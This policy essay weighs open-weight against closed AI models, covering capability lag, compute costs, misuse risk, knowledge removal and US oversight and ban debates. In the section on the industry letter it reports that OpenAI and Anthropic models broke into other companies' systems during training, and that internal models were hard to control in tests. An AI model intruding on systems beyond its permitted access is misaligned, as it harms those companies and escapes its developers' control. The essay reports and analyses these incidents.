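In security, it matters whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first. Suppose a flaw in a payment program would take a skilled person 20 hours to find. The newest closed model could probably find it today. A programmer checking the program with an open model that manages 11-hour tasks would have to wait about three months for an open model that could find it. In that time, an attacker could use the closed model to attack the program.

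In AI research, a lead can also grow. Suppose a leading developer's own models let it do two years of research in one, while the makers of open models continue at the old pace. After a year, a gap of four months' work would have grown to:

4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months' work

Raschka's measurements of public models don't fit this pattern so far. Anthropic says distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If so, Anthropic's new defences against distillation could lengthen the lag.

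### Models and processors that nobody can download

Comparisons of public models understate the leading developers' advantage. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months and an open model takes another four to match it, the total lag is seven months:

2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.9

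The developer's staff could then give their model tasks almost four times as long as anyone could give an open one. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between companies could be smaller than this.

According to Axios, the internal models had been hard to control in tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Keeping them internal would prevent strangers from misusing them, but the company still could, and outsiders would have no way to check. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

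Developers sometimes let a few outsiders use a model that they consider too dangerous to sell. Anthropic, for example, gave its cybersecurity model Mythos to a small group of partners. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July the US government began to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models. This moved some of the power to grant access from the developers to the government, but none of it to the public.

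Even people with the same weights can't all run the same number of copies. Suppose that a set of 24 H100 processors, at a cost of $600,000, can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as 50 agents at once, and that each agent does the work of one person. A software firm that buys one such set has 50 agents. An organisation that wanted a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's would need 2,600 sets:

130,000 ÷ 50 × $600,000 = $1.56 billion

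A large company or a government could afford this, but a small software firm could not. Open weights may even help some powerful organisations more than anyone else. A government with plenty of processors but no good model of its own could download one and run enough copies to do the work of a huge workforce.

### Dangerous abilities in models that nobody can recall

A model that helps a programmer find and fix a security flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. This risk is harder to manage with open weights because, as Tse and colleagues point out, the developer can't trace an attack to a user, and one person can send thousands of others a version without safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a firm that trains a model on its own code may make it less safe without meaning to.

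They leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that releasing the weights increases it. They also argue that the risk of misuse from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and altering these models takes so much computing power and skill. The expense that prevents a freelancer from running Kimi at home also stops many criminals. But this barrier may not last, because models that run on a gaming card have tended to catch up within about a year.

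Open models also help defenders, and whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on the field. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often repair it within days. Anthropic worries that biology is different, because attackers might use a sufficiently capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wants developers to test for such abilities before release instead of assuming that openness favours either side.

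Some makers try to remove dangerous knowledge before they release a model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Moonshot then tested how often its models could exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
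| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a tenth of the ability (9.5 ÷ 90.5), but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's model from three months earlier. Much of the ability probably comes from programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others show it too.

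Removing knowledge from a model has an advantage over training it to refuse, because removal is harder to undo. Someone who wants to restore the knowledge has to find suitable material and teach it to the model, rather than only change the model's behaviour. A well-resourced group could do this, but an amateur might not manage it.

### Open weights as a check on power

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because each becomes a single point of failure and outsiders can't see when one goes wrong. Recent accidents give this some support. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models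 broke into other companies' systems during training.

An essay published by Chatham House, a British think tank, treats decentralising AI as a goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy. According to the essay, if governments required developers to have a licence, only the largest companies might be able to get one. Konwinski adds that safety depends on finding and correcting errors, which works better when more researchers can study the strongest models.

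The best argument for open weights as a check on power is that nobody remains the only holder of an ability for long, as long as new open models keep appearing. If open models lag by four months, then four months from now a newspaper, a court or a small country could rent one as good as the best closed model on sale today. A group that needed a year to prepare a seizure of power would face opponents with better tools than it had when it started.

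This protection is limited because the group would also have better tools by then, and more processors to run them. The protection fails if the group can carry out its plan before open models catch up, if the leader's research begins to widen the gap, or if the makers of open models stop releasing them.

The letter is also weaker evidence than its list of signatories suggests. Nvidia signed it, and so did many hosts and cloud companies that earn money when people run open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined although most of the models they offer are closed. They gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release weights.

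### Restricted release with public oversight

The abilities that give a developer the most strategic power are often the most dangerous to publish. This is the best reason to restrict the strongest models while making sure that people other than their developers can use or examine them. Under 80,000 Hours' proposal, for example, a legislature could check a company's advice with an equally good model.

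Restrictions needn't apply to every open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release a model. It found that developers and governments had no common standard for deciding this. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and supports proposals that exempt weaker ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits for open models, because developers can't add safeguards after release.

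A sensible threshold for testing would probably exempt a novelist's small local model but cover models like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tests in one country wouldn't be enough, since anyone can download a model released in another. Anthropic thinks China might agree to some limits, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

The quality of the oversight matters as much as the restriction. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the White House doesn't intend to publish the details. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. People outside the government therefore can't tell whether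 officials treat all developers fairly. 80,000 Hours warns that oversight of this kind can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

The American framework also exempts open models from testing, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua specifies that the exemption covers American open models. These are harder to control than the closed models the government does test, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but nobody can withdraw an open one. The exemption makes sense only while American open models are too weak to be very dangerous. Officials may review them later if their abilities improve sharply.

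### Who would pay for the next model

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, argues against relying on open models. If they came to dominate the market, he says, private investors would have less reason to pay for better ones, and the state would end up providing AI.

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Suppose a model costs $3 billion and its developer sells 500 trillion tokens before it becomes outdated. To recover the cost of training, the developer has to charge this much more than it spends on running the model:

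$3 billion ÷ 500 million = $6 per million tokens

If hosts sell an equally good open model at close to cost, customers won't pay the extra $6. The developer then loses money on the model, and investors won't pay for the next one. A government could pay instead, but open weights would then have moved power from a few companies to a single state, including power over what the model refuses to do and who gets the newest version.

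The argument that open models reduce the leading developers' power depends on open models being as good as closed ones. If they lag behind, the developer of a closed model has time to earn back its costs, much as a drug company does under a patent. A shorter lag weakens the leading developers but also gives them less time to earn the money for their next models. So far, customers have kept paying much more for Anthropic's models even though open models lag by only a few months.

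Private companies have other ways to pay for open models, such as Nvidia's chip sales and Moonshot's revenue-sharing deals. This income might not cover the cost of the most advanced models, particularly if that cost keeps rising. But it makes open models less likely to leave the state as the only funder willing to pay.

Konwinski and Chatham House's essay both favor openness and call for more public money, but neither supports making the state the only provider. A publicly funded model with open weights would limit the government's power more than a closed one, since people could keep and alter their copies. The government could still decide whether to fund a successor.

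### The American debate over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led American officials to consider limits on Chinese open models. Citing Axios, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options as restrictions on government purchases, warnings about cybersecurity and pressure from regulators. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to use those companies' technology.

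Microsoft published the industry letter on July 24. Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied this on July 27. In Anthropic's statement, he calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because criminals and foreign armies would ignore the ban. He would rather restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to train stronger models.

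Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its strongest competitors, and safety tests may be easier for a large company to afford. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the proposals as well as a safety one.

By mid-October, the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). It was relying instead on bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

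The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, was still lobbying Congress on December 2 to preserve access to open-weight AI models (Dille, 2026).

A future ban on publishing weights would face legal and practical problems. Courts might treat publication as speech protected by the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats this question as open but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

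A ban on Chinese models would mainly affect companies the government can easily find. American hosts would have to stop selling Kimi, and a software firm that used it would have to switch to a weaker American open model or pay for a closed one. The leading developers would gain pricing power. A novelist or a criminal with a copy of Qwen on a laptop could probably go on using it without anyone noticing.
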